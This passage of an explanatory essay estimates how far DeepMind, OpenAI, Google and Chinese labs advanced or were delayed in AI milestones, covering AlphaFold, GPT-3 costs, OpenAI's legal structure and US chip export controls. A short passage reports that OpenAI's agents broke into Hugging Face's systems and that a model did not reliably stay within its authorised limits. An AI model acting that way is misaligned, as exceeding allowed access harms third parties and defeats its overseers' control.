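RNA, a related molecule, gives some idea of what would have happened without the archive. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports that neural networks were still no better than older methods at predicting RNA structures in the 2024 contest. According to the paper, this is probably mainly because the archive has far fewer RNA structures, although RNA may also be a harder problem.

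However, a shortage of protein structures did not hold the academic groups back between 2018 and 2020. AlphaFold 2 trained on experimental structures released by the end of April 2018, so every group at CASP13 could have used the same ones.

AlQuraishi thought drug companies had even less excuse. They had the money and a commercial interest in predicting protein structures, and some had private collections of structures that rivalled the public archive for certain protein families. Yet they spent almost nothing on better prediction methods and assigned their researchers to individual drugs instead.

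### How quickly others caught up

DeepMind's talks at CASP13 were detailed enough for many groups to reproduce the first AlphaFold right away. At CASP14 in 2020, David Baker's group at the University of Washington placed second, with about the accuracy that AlQuraishi had expected the field to reach in 2022.

The talk on AlphaFold 2 covered only the general ideas, but Baker's group still released RoseTTAFold in June 2021, a month before DeepMind published its method. RoseTTAFold was more accurate than every CASP14 entry except AlphaFold 2, and it could predict a typical protein's shape in about ten minutes on a gaming computer. AlQuraishi's group and its partners then used DeepMind's published description to build OpenFold, a copy of AlphaFold 2 that others could retrain.

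In May 2024 DeepMind published AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules. DeepMind withheld the code for six months, but *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* explains that the training data were public. Others had similar programs within the year.

| Program | Release | Time since DeepMind's result | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
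| RoseTTAFold | June 2021 | 6–7 months | Below AlphaFold 2 |
| OpenFold | June 2022 | 19 months | About equal to AlphaFold 2 |
| Chai-1, from the start-up Chai Discovery | September 2024 | 4 months | 77% on a test of drug-like molecules, against 76% for AlphaFold 3 |
| Boltz-1, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology | November 2024 | 6 months | Close to AlphaFold 3 |

OpenFold followed AlphaFold 2's training procedure and so needed a similar amount of compute. Boltz-1's developers estimated that they used about a quarter of the compute DeepMind used for AlphaFold 3. The OpenFold group released a preview of its own version of AlphaFold 3 in October 2025, about 17 months after DeepMind's paper.

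Even with these programs, the field still depended on DeepMind's ideas. In the 2024 contest, a server from an academic group slightly outperformed AlphaFold 3 on single proteins, but Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that most entrants, including that group, used some version of AlphaFold.

### How much earlier the result came

The first AlphaFold probably reached its level of accuracy about two years before other groups would have. AlQuraishi thought that without it, the gains from Xu's and Zhang's approaches might not have been combined until CASP14.

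AlphaFold 2 had a larger effect, and the time other groups took to replicate it understates that effect because they already knew something about the method. Baker's group had heard roughly how DeepMind achieved near-experimental accuracy, and OpenFold's developers had the full method. Before CASP14, nobody knew whether such accuracy would take a year or several decades.

AlQuraishi's 2018 forecast is more useful. He expected it to take another ten years, until about 2028, for most scores to pass 90. By 2020 the best academic group was two years ahead of his expectations, which suggests a date two years earlier, 2026. But academics already had early versions of several of AlphaFold 2's components, and an especially successful group might have combined them in time for the 2022 contest. DeepMind therefore probably brought the result forward by two to six years, most likely about four. If DeepMind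 had never entered the field, the delay might have been a year or two longer, because the other groups could not have built on its 2018 methods.

Larger grants for the existing groups would probably have closed only part of this gap, since each group would still have needed its own discoveries and publications. A public funder could have tried to copy DeepMind's approach by hiring 20 researchers and engineers for four years. This would have cost an estimated $16 million plus computing, a tiny fraction of the cost of measuring the protein structures. American agencies had already spent large sums on measuring structures, but they divided the work among many laboratories.

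## Large language models: OpenAI, Google and the training of GPT-3

A large team at DeepMind worked on protein structure for four years. Google made no similar commitment to the transformer, which its researchers had published in June 2017. OpenAI, a much smaller laboratory, used the transformer to build a series of language models and published the third, GPT-3, in May 2020.

### What GPT-3 showed and what it needed

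A language model learns to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a text. Earlier models usually needed extra training on thousands of examples before they could do a particular task well. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, reported that GPT-3 often needed only 10 to 100 examples, placed before the question, and no change to its weights. Without a reference text, it correctly answered 71.2% of the questions in a trivia test, more than models trained specially for the test and tested under the same condition. On another set of questions, GPT-3 scored about 30%, compared with 4% for GPT-2 the year before. GPT-3 was still weak at some tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, and *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) lists two well-known benchmarks on which specially trained models still did better.

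GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, or adjustable weights, over 100 times as many as GPT-2. Training takes about six operations per parameter for every token (a word or part of one), and GPT-3 processed 300 billion tokens:

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP

If each of OpenAI's V100 GPUs did 28 trillion useful operations a second, the run took about 3.1 million GPU-hours. At $1.50 an hour, that comes to $4.7 million, about 140 times the estimate for one AlphaFold 2 run. Paying the paper's 31 authors for a year would have cost $6.2 million at the $200,000 each assumed for earlier teams. Salaries were much larger than the cost of the final training for AlphaGo and AlphaFold, but the two were similar for GPT-3, and trial runs could easily have made compute the larger expense.

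The work also needed many different skills. In *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a workshop participant compares it to a particle accelerator experiment, because different teams have to run the computers, develop the algorithms and test the model for problems.

### A charity that wanted billions

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit. Its founders had planned to raise $100 million, but one of them, Elon Musk, urged them to announce $1 billion. *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that the non-profit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

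Later that year, OpenAI (2024) published many of the founders' emails in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. In February 2016 Ilya Sutskever, who had helped build AlexNet, wrote that large clusters of computers mattered less than ideas. By June 2017 he thought 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly. He explained that until recently nobody could spread one experiment over hundreds of GPUs. Google's extra machines had only let it run more experiments at once, so a university could still compete. New techniques had removed that limit, and the smallest competitive cluster was now 10 to 100 times larger.

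In July Sutskever asked for an increase from 600 GPUs to 5,000, which would cost up to $18 million over the next year. He thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, might need less than $10 billion of hardware. But he wrote that OpenAI was short of "smart people trying out ideas". In November his co-founder Greg Brockman noted that OpenAI needed at most $150 million for 2018 and that more dollars "wouldn't make us move faster", according to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026). Money was therefore probably not the main limit on OpenAI's progress in late 2017. The founders worried about later years, when they expected to need billions.

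Musk agreed that OpenAI needed a for-profit company, but he wanted majority ownership and control of it. The others refused, and he left in February 2018. A month earlier, Brockman had told him that potential backers were somewhat interested in donating and very interested in investing. Brockman also wrote that pay was almost the only reason OpenAI lost recruits. A for-profit company could help attract both investors and staff by offering them a share of future profits.

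In March 2019 OpenAI set up such a company under the non-profit's control, with a cap on investors' returns. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. David Luan, who led engineering at OpenAI, says in Latent Space's *Why Google failed to make GPT-3* that he demonstrated a slightly enlarged GPT-2 at the last pitch meeting. GPT-2, which OpenAI had developed mostly as a charity, thus helped it raise the money for larger models.

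### Musk's lawsuit and the present structure

OpenAI chose which emails to publish while it was defending itself against Musk, who sued in 2024. He accused Brockman and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, of turning a charity he had funded into a business for their own benefit. But his lawyers also wrote, in a filing that OpenAI quotes, that the founders had come to doubt in 2017 that donations would be enough. The filing cites Musk's own testimony as its source for the founders' discussions of a for-profit arm. The two sides mainly disagreed about whether OpenAI had kept its promises.

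At the trial in 2026, Musk had to explain why he had waited until 2024 to sue. He testified that suspecting someone might steal your car is different from them actually stealing it, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026). The nine-person advisory jury unanimously found that he had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding on 18 May and dismissed his claims, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026).

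The jury therefore never decided whether OpenAI had broken its charitable mission. Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits* reports that Musk announced an appeal, and SFist reports that an antitrust question remained open. The documents are more useful than the verdict for the history of GPT-3.

In 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the corporation and owned a stake in it worth about $130 billion at the time. The company's valuation had reached $852 billion by the end of the trial.

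### Could the charity have trained GPT-3?

The charity could probably have paid for the final training, which cost an estimated $4.7 million, about 3% of what donors had given. In December 2018 Altman told Musk that OpenAI had enough money for about two years, even with aggressive growth. That money would have lasted until after GPT-3 appeared. A cluster of 5,000 V100s could have trained the model in 26 days, but the budget Sutskever proposed in 2017 allowed only about $2,400 per GPU, which would have bought slower cards.

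Experiments would have been harder to afford. If trial runs used ten times as much compute as the final run, they cost $47 million, about a third of all the donations. OpenAI also trained GPT-3 on a cluster supplied by Microsoft, and in May 2020 Microsoft described a machine with 10,000 GPUs that it had built for OpenAI. A charity with enough money for two years might have tried a smaller model first and waited for the results before spending more. The for-profit arm therefore probably brought GPT-3 forward by less than a year, and possibly not at all.

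It mattered much more for GPT-4, the next major model. Altman later said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, which would have used up most of the money the charity had ever raised.

### How Google divided its computers

In his July 2017 email, Sutskever guessed from outside the company that Google Brain, Google's main AI group apart from DeepMind, had around 100,000 GPUs, about 167 times OpenAI's 600. With the halving time for image recognition, the cost formula would put OpenAI more than six years behind Google, but OpenAI reached the milestone first.

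Luan, who moved from OpenAI to Google and led Google's language-model work for a year, blames Google's failure to beat OpenAI on the way it shared out its computers. Researchers received credits, which they spent on chips at prices set by supply and demand. Anyone who wanted to run a giant job had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues to give up their own work. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, was already talking in 2017 about models with a trillion parameters. Luan thinks Google would have beaten OpenAI easily if it had given Shazeer half its TPUs.

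At OpenAI, by contrast, managers moved people and machines to projects that were starting to work and closed others. They also cared less about academic novelty. Luan recalls that the GPT-2 paper described the model in about a paragraph because it was a standard transformer. He also recalls expecting senior researchers to hate it. Brockman had told Musk in 2018 that OpenAI did not encourage its staff to write papers.

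Luan helped to run OpenAI, so his account may be biased in its favour. He joined Google only after leaving OpenAI, so he probably saw the credit system first-hand only after GPT-3 was finished. But when an interviewer described Luan's explanation to Jeff Dean, Google's chief AI scientist, in Latent Space's *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*, Dean said he "would somewhat agree". Dean had written a one-page memo calling it stupid to split computers and the best researchers among separate projects at Brain, elsewhere in Google Research and at DeepMind. The DeepMind models he mentioned, Chinchilla and Flamingo, date from 2022, which suggests that the split lasted for at least two years after GPT-3.

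Google's earlier models suggest that the credit system was less decisive. In October 2019 Google published T5, a language model with 11 billion parameters, trained with about a tenth of GPT-3's compute. In January 2020 it announced Meena, a chatbot it had trained for 30 days on 2,048 TPU cores. If the cores ran at a third of their top speed, training Meena took about 10^23 FLOP, a third as much as GPT-3. But Meena had only 2.6 billion parameters, and Google trained it on the same conversations more than 160 times.

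Some researchers at Google could therefore get enough compute for a very large job, but they used it differently. The credit system would have made a run three times the size of Meena's harder to arrange, but it was probably at least as important that Google had not decided to try one enormous general model.

OpenAI made that decision fairly late. In January 2018 Brockman described self-play, which DeepMind had used for AlphaGo, as the credible path forward. Altman's update that December still began with a video game and a robot hand, and gave language only a few lines. Luan traces the language work to Alec Radford, a researcher who became obsessed with transformers. OpenAI had not planned GPT-3 years ahead, but it could shift resources quickly once GPT-2 worked.

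Google merged Brain and DeepMind in April 2023 and released Gemini, the joint model Dean had proposed, that December. Pooling resources did not prevent later delays. In *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, Nolan (2026) reports another major restructuring after models were late and several prominent people left.

### How soon others matched GPT-3

Several groups published models of similar size within about a year and a half. The last column compares their training compute with GPT-3's, using the same calculation from parameters and tokens.

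| Model | Developer | Published | Months after GPT-3 | Compute (GPT-3 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α | Huawei and partners, China | April 2021 | 11 | 0.15 |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver, South Korea | May 2021 | 12 | No clear figure |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs, Israel | August 2021 | 14 | 1.0 |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur, China | October 2021 | 16 | 0.8 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 18 | 1.6 |
| BLOOM | BigScience, an international group | July 2022 | 25 | 1.2 |

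PanGu-α matched GPT-3 in size, with 200 billion parameters, but it processed only about 40 billion tokens in training and so used much less compute. Jurassic-1 is better evidence, because a start-up far smaller than Google trained a model of GPT-3's size on as much text just over a year after GPT-3.

DeepMind trained Gopher in November and December 2020, about six months after OpenAI published GPT-3, but spent a year testing it before describing it publicly. Gopher's publication date therefore makes the gap between the two models look longer than it was. OpenAI must have finished training GPT-3 some time before publishing it, so the two training runs were a little more than six months apart. On a test covering 57 subjects, Gopher scored 60%, compared with 44% for GPT-3.

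BLOOM was trained on a public budget. More than 1,000 researchers contributed to the project, and the French government provided about €3 million worth of time on the Jean Zay supercomputer. Training took less than four months on 384 GPUs. Meta had far more money but published its own copy of GPT-3 only two months before BLOOM, so part of BLOOM's 25-month lag behind GPT-3 came from the time it took anyone to decide on such a project and organise it.

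### Months or years

All these groups knew that GPT-3 worked, so their lags may understate how long the field would have taken without it. The growth of earlier models gives a second estimate. Brown and colleagues list the largest ones, whose size rose from 100 million parameters in mid-2018 to 17 billion in February 2020, or tenfold every nine months. At that rate, a model of GPT-3's size would have appeared in November 2020. The growth rate since GPT-2 gives January 2021 instead. By this measure, OpenAI was six to eight months ahead of the trend.

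However, OpenAI had built two of the models in that trend, and its success with GPT-2 had encouraged others to build bigger ones. The milestone was GPT-3's ability to learn tasks from a few examples as well as its size. Google usually gave its language models extra training for each task, so its researchers might have built an equally large model without looking closely at this ability.

Without OpenAI, the result would probably have come six months to two years later, with a delay of about one year most likely. Most of that lead came from OpenAI's willingness to concentrate its people and computers on one model. Its change of legal structure contributed months at most. If Google had given Shazeer the computers in 2018, it might have reached the same result in 2019, because it already had the design, the chips and plenty of text.

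### What universities could still do

Training GPT-3 cost more than an ordinary research grant would cover, whereas a graduate student could afford to train AlexNet. In *The growing influence of industry in AI research*, Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023) found that companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. By then, company models had on average 29 times as many parameters as university models. About 70% of new AI PhDs in North America went to companies in 2020, up from 21% in 2004.

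*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu and others, 2024) found that purely academic teams had become less common in research that needs a lot of compute, especially on large general models. The timing is consistent with rising costs driving them out, but higher salaries also drew researchers into companies, and the study cannot separate the two effects. Volunteers were also limited by compute. EleutherAI, a volunteer group that used donated computers, reached a model size of 20 billion parameters in February 2022, about a ninth of GPT-3's size.

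Universities had more success with models that companies gave away. In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA to researchers, including a version with 13 billion parameters that beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks. Within weeks, a Stanford group had spent less than $600 turning a smaller version into a model that followed instructions. Besiroglu and his colleagues found a shift towards building on companies' models across academic research.

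Governments have since bought much larger computers. Britain opened Isambard-AI, which has 5,448 chips, in July 2025. If each chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, the machine could train GPT-3 in under two days. Training Grok 4, which Musk's company xAI released the same month, would take it about seven years, based on Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million to a project led by the Allen Institute for AI to build open models for science. The European Union plans several centres with about 100,000 chips each, which companies will use as well as universities. It approved the legal basis for them in January 2026.

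These schemes make it easy to repeat the milestones of 2020, and they help academics study how large models work. But they are too small and have too many users for a university to expect to reach the next milestone first.

### Trained but not released

A laboratory can reach a result long before outsiders see it. Using release dates alone would make Google look further behind than it was.

| Model | When it existed | When the public could use it | Gap |
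|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full version | February 2019 | November 2019 | 9 months |
| Gopher | December 2020 | Never | None to measure |
| LaMDA | May 2021 at the latest | March 2023 | At least 22 months |
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | March 2023 | 7 months |

LaMDA was Google's successor to Meena, and its largest version used slightly more training compute than GPT-3. Google showed it in May 2021 but kept it from general use, partly because managers feared that false or offensive answers would damage the company's reputation. The public first got full access through Google's chatbot Bard, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. More money would not have shortened this delay. OpenAI had similarly held back the full GPT-2 because it feared that people would use it to produce misleading text.

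Pausing training delays a laboratory's research, whereas holding back a finished model delays only its use. OpenAI paused training in August 2026, after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI describes a two-week pause in part of its training and a hold on its largest planned run until 28 August. The Associated Press reported another pause in September, this time for OpenAI's latest models.

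That month Reuters also reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. The August pause probably caused a delay of weeks. The September pause has no fixed end, because OpenAI said it would resume training only when confident in its additional safeguards.

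## Chinese laboratories under American chip export controls

Universities fell behind in large language models partly because they could not pay for enough compute. Since October 2022, American export controls have stopped Chinese laboratories from buying the best AI chips even when they have the money. The controls are therefore close to an experiment on the effect of compute alone.

### How the rules changed

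The rules of October 2022 covered advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and made it illegal to sell Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips to China. One test was how fast a chip could exchange data with others, so Nvidia designed a version for China, the H800, with slower connections. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, replaced that test with one based on computing power per unit of chip area, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains. The new test covered the H800, which Chinese companies had by then been able to buy legally for months.

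In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended chip export controls to many more countries. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), it also put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time. The government never enforced the rule.

President Trump loosened the controls in December 2025 by allowing sales of the H200, an improved H100. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed banned. The terms took effect in January 2026:

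- BIS reviews each application on its merits instead of presuming that it will refuse.
- An independent laboratory in the United States tests samples before export.
- Shipments of a chip to China and Macau cannot exceed half of the quantity shipped to American customers for use at home.
- Chips that enter the United States on their way to China incur a 25% duty.

Few H200s reached China, partly because the Chinese government did not want them. By May 2026 American officials had approved ten Chinese buyers for up to 75,000 chips each. The buyers held back from buying after guidance from Beijing, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026). In the quarter ending 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, or about 80,000 chips at an assumed $30,000 each.

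Financial Express's *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) cites Reuters reports that several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 more were being held in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. At $30,000 each, the held chips would be worth $18 billion, which is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales for the quarter. Probably tens of thousands reached Chinese laboratories. Nvidia announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping H200s to China, without giving a reason.

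A day earlier, BIS had issued a rule against renting chips abroad. A supplier now needs a licence to send chips to any data centre in the world that gives a Chinese-owned company access to more computing power than about 750 H100s. That figure comes from The Vanguard's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule came too late to affect any of the models discussed below.

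### DeepSeek's money and chips

DeepSeek, a laboratory in Hangzhou, is the best-documented case. High-Flyer, a hedge fund that reportedly managed $8 billion, founded it in 2023, according to Fortune (2025). The fund also gave DeepSeek access to 10,000 A100 chips, a stock that only the largest Chinese technology companies could match.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, that "money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the ban on advanced chips. He also thought Chinese companies innovated too little because they lacked confidence and did not know how to organise talented people. He estimated that China's best models needed four times as much compute as the world's best to achieve the same result, a handicap equivalent to losing three-quarters of their chips. He attributed a factor of two to less efficient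 designs and training, and another factor of two to poorer use of data.

### What V3 and R1 cost

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and reported that training took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour (DeepSeek, 2024). V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is about ten times GPT-3's training compute for a similar amount of money.

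The $5.576 million excludes earlier research and trial runs, as DeepSeek's paper states. If trial runs used ten times as much compute as the final run, they would have cost another $56 million. Buying the 2,048 H800s in the cluster would have cost about $61 million at $30,000 each, and salaries would add to the total.

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a version of V3 trained further to reason step by step before answering. DeepSeek later said this training cost $294,000. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* notes that this was in addition to roughly $6 million for the underlying model. CTV News' *China’s DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* reports that R1 trained for 80 hours on 512 H800s. At $2 an hour per chip, that would cost only about $82,000, so the $294,000 must include other work.

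Nvidia says that it delivered the H800s before the ban covered them, so DeepSeek trained both models on chips the rules allowed. Many people nevertheless took the models' low costs as proof that the controls had failed. American officials claimed that DeepSeek had also obtained large numbers of H100s after the ban, which Nvidia denied.

### Did the next model come late?

DeepSeek does not appear to have publicly promised a date for its next major model. Claims that it missed a release date come from press reports citing unnamed sources.

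| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | V2 released | Public release |
| December 2024 | V3 released | Public release |
| May 2025 | Planned launch of R2, R1's successor | Unnamed sources |
| August 2025 | Report that training on Huawei chips had failed | Unnamed sources |
| February 2026 | V4 expected within a week | Press report citing an unnamed American official |
| April 2026 | Preview of V4 released | Public release |
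| August 2026 | Full V4 released | Public release |

The Financial Times reported that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips, and that technical problems then forced it to return to Nvidia's for training. If this is right, Chinese industrial policy caused part of the delay, although the American controls were a major reason for that policy.

DeepSeek's public releases slowed. V3 came seven months after V2, but the preview of V4 came 16 months after V3. At the earlier pace, V4 would have appeared in July 2025, nine months sooner. The shortage of chips probably delayed V4 by nine months at most, because V4 was a more ambitious model and DeepSeek released improved versions of V3 in the meantime.

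A shortage of high-quality labelled data may also have held DeepSeek back. The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting* (2026) is a translation of an unconfirmed recording in which Liang tells investors that half of the core researchers are labelling data. He says that DeepSeek cannot afford as much high-quality labelling as American companies, but later says that the bottleneck is time rather than money or chips, because Chinese companies started this work only about six months before the meeting.

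### How far behind Chinese models are

The size of the gap between Chinese and American models depends on what is measured. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one index and calculates how long the best Chinese model takes to match a score first reached by the best American model. It found that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023.

In a May analysis for Epoch AI, Edwards and Emberson (2026) compare models whose weights anyone can download with models that companies keep private. This measures the gap between the United States and China only indirectly, because open models can come from anywhere, though many of the strongest are Chinese. The UK AI Security Institute's estimate covers only computer security, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software.

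DeepSeek's own estimate is much longer, according to minutes of an investor meeting that the company has not confirmed. Zhang reported the estimate in July 2026 in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*.

| Comparison | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models on Epoch AI's index | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Open and closed models on the same index | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
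| Cyber tasks, UK AI Security Institute | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| DeepSeek and leading American companies, from the minutes | Reported July 2026 | 12 to 18 months |

Comparisons of public models may underestimate the gap between Chinese and American laboratories. American companies sometimes hold back a finished model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, and developers can tune a model to do well on popular benchmarks. Liang may have been allowing for unreleased American models. He was also asking investors for money to buy chips, so he had a reason to emphasise how far behind DeepSeek was.

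Kimi K3, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, looks much closer to the frontier. Moonshot published the model's results on 35 benchmarks. According to a count by the commentator scaling01 (2026) in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, it beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot chose those benchmarks, but Kimi K3 also came third on an independent index, behind those two models.

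The gap between Chinese and American models does not seem to have grown since the controls began. In 2021, before the controls, Chinese models of GPT-3's size were already 11 to 16 months behind it. This comparison is rough because it matches models by size rather than performance. It also does not rule out that Chinese laboratories would have caught up completely with unlimited access to chips.

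### Did scarcity make them more efficient?

Some people argue that the controls backfired by forcing Chinese researchers to do more with less. V3's design gives this argument some support.

V3 is a mixture of experts. Many of its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and for each token the model scores the experts and uses only the few with the highest scores. V3 therefore has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 5.5% of them at a time. An expert that is chosen too often can overload the chips it runs on while others sit idle. Developers usually discouraged this by adding a penalty during training, but a large penalty made the model worse. DeepSeek instead added a number to each expert's score, lowering the number when the expert was overused and raising it when the expert was underused. The number affects which experts the model uses, but not how heavily it weights their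 outputs.

DeepSeek also stored many values with 8 bits to save memory and time, and scheduled the work so that chips could calculate while exchanging data. The scheduling is the clearest sign of the controls' influence, because Nvidia had slowed the H800's data exchange to satisfy the 2022 rules.

Chip scarcity did not produce the basic design of DeepSeek's V3, which is a mixture of experts. DeepSeek's paper cites earlier work on such designs by Noam Shazeer and others at Google, which had plenty of chips. Training V3 also took about as much computing as would be expected for a model of its kind. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard formulas to predict a training run of 2.5 million GPU-hours, slightly less than DeepSeek reported.

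Efficiency gains also do less to close the gap when competitors can copy them. DeepSeek published its methods, so American laboratories could use them on many more chips. Liang argued in the leaked recording that American companies take costs less seriously because they don't need to economize, which could leave Chinese companies with a lasting price advantage. That is plausible, but a lower price brings a milestone forward only if the laboratory uses the savings to train a better model.

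According to the minutes, DeepSeek believes it has matched the results of American leaders with about a twentieth of their compute, 12 to 18 months later. This is roughly the lag the delay formula predicts for a laboratory with no special efficiency. Epoch AI's best guess is that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result tenfold a year. At that rate, a laboratory with a twentieth of the compute would be about 16 months behind.

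### Other sources of compute and methods

Chinese laboratories had more compute than legal chip sales suggest. In January 2025 the chip analyst Dylan Patel said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle, Google and other cloud companies, and that ByteDance and other Chinese firms were driving much of the recent data-centre growth in Malaysia. It was unclear whether US rules allowed Chinese companies to rent computing power. BIS once advised that its rules did not cover the sale of computing power as a service, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), but it now maintains that its 2023 rules already prohibited such rentals to Chinese companies.

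Renting may have become a much larger source of compute than licensed purchases. The Vanguard's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) cites a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the November rule could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion in the following year. Nvidia's licensed sales to China were under $10 billion a year when it stopped them.

Smuggling is harder to measure. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* reports that Epoch AI analyzed trade figures and found them consistent with more than $3 billion of chips being smuggled into China through Malaysia between April 2024 and June 2025.

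The best technical evidence of which chips a model was trained on comes from UnemploymentLabs, a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue. Developers begin training by setting a model's weights to random numbers, and the pattern of these numbers depends on how many processing units the chip has. Hopper chips have 132, while Blackwell chips have 148 or 152. Some weights barely change during training, so the group could search the published weights for the original pattern. It tested the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and the method was right every time, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* (2026).

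Six Chinese models released since April 2026, including two versions of DeepSeek's V4 and Kimi K3, contain traces that match Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The match shows which type of chip generated the numbers that training started from, but not where the chips were or whether they did the rest of the training. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026) adds that no outside group has fully repeated the tests on physical chips, and that the latest models examined from Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi still matched Nvidia's older Hopper chips. Chinese companies therefore probably had uneven access to Blackwell chips.

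Chinese laboratories may also have saved compute by training on the outputs of American models. The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek’s next big release* reports that all three companies have complained about this. The companies have a commercial interest in complaining, and their complaints don't show how much time the practice saved. Published research probably helped more laboratories, since anyone could use it without access to a rival's model.

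### How much the controls delayed

Chinese executives disagree about how much the controls matter. In June 2025 Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, played down their effect and pointed to China's energy supply, telecommunications networks and use of AI in factories, according to Caixin's *Huawei Founder Says U.S. Chip Ban Won’t Hold China Back* (2025). Huawei sells chips that compete with Nvidia's, so he had a reason to sound confident. A year later, Liang attributed every difference between China and the United States in talent, models and applications to computing power, according to the minutes Zhang reported. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, said that the November 2026 rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*.

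Liang's explanation includes money as well as export controls. Money had become a problem for DeepSeek by 2026, though it may not have been one in 2024. The company raised more than $7 billion in May 2026, its first outside funding, but Liang told investors that even if it spent all its money on compute, it could not train a model as large as the biggest American ones. He thought those models used about 800 billion parameters for each token.

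The controls are an imperfect experiment on compute because Chinese laboratories also had smaller budgets and started labelling data later, and their own government kept out chips that the United States was willing to sell. Huawei's chips could replace only some of the missing ones. According to the minutes, Huawei's newest system is comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell systems, but the company can make only a limited number.

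The controls have probably delayed Chinese milestones by three to seven months on average. Chinese laboratories trail American ones by an average of seven months on Epoch AI's index, so a much longer delay would imply that they would have overtaken American laboratories without the controls. If the controls reduced a laboratory's compute by half to three-quarters, and better methods bring a tenfold gain each year, the delay would be about four to seven months. The compute loss is a guess, and help from published research could make the delay shorter. The delay may have been longer for DeepSeek, which had to wait 16 months for its next major model.

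The effect could grow from 2027, because the November rule gives data centres that already serve Chinese companies 90 days to obtain a licence. If BIS refuses most of these licences and can enforce the rule, Chinese laboratories will lose what may be their largest source of advanced chips.

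## Estimates of how far less money would delay AI progress

The export controls held back some laboratories while their rivals kept growing and publishing. Modern AI has not had a field-wide loss of funding, so estimates of how much one would delay progress come from researchers' judgement and from models.

### What AI researchers think

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Respondents estimated how much less progress AI would have made if only half as much of a given input had been available over the past decade (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). The five inputs were researcher effort, the falling cost of computing, work on training data, funding, and progress in algorithms.

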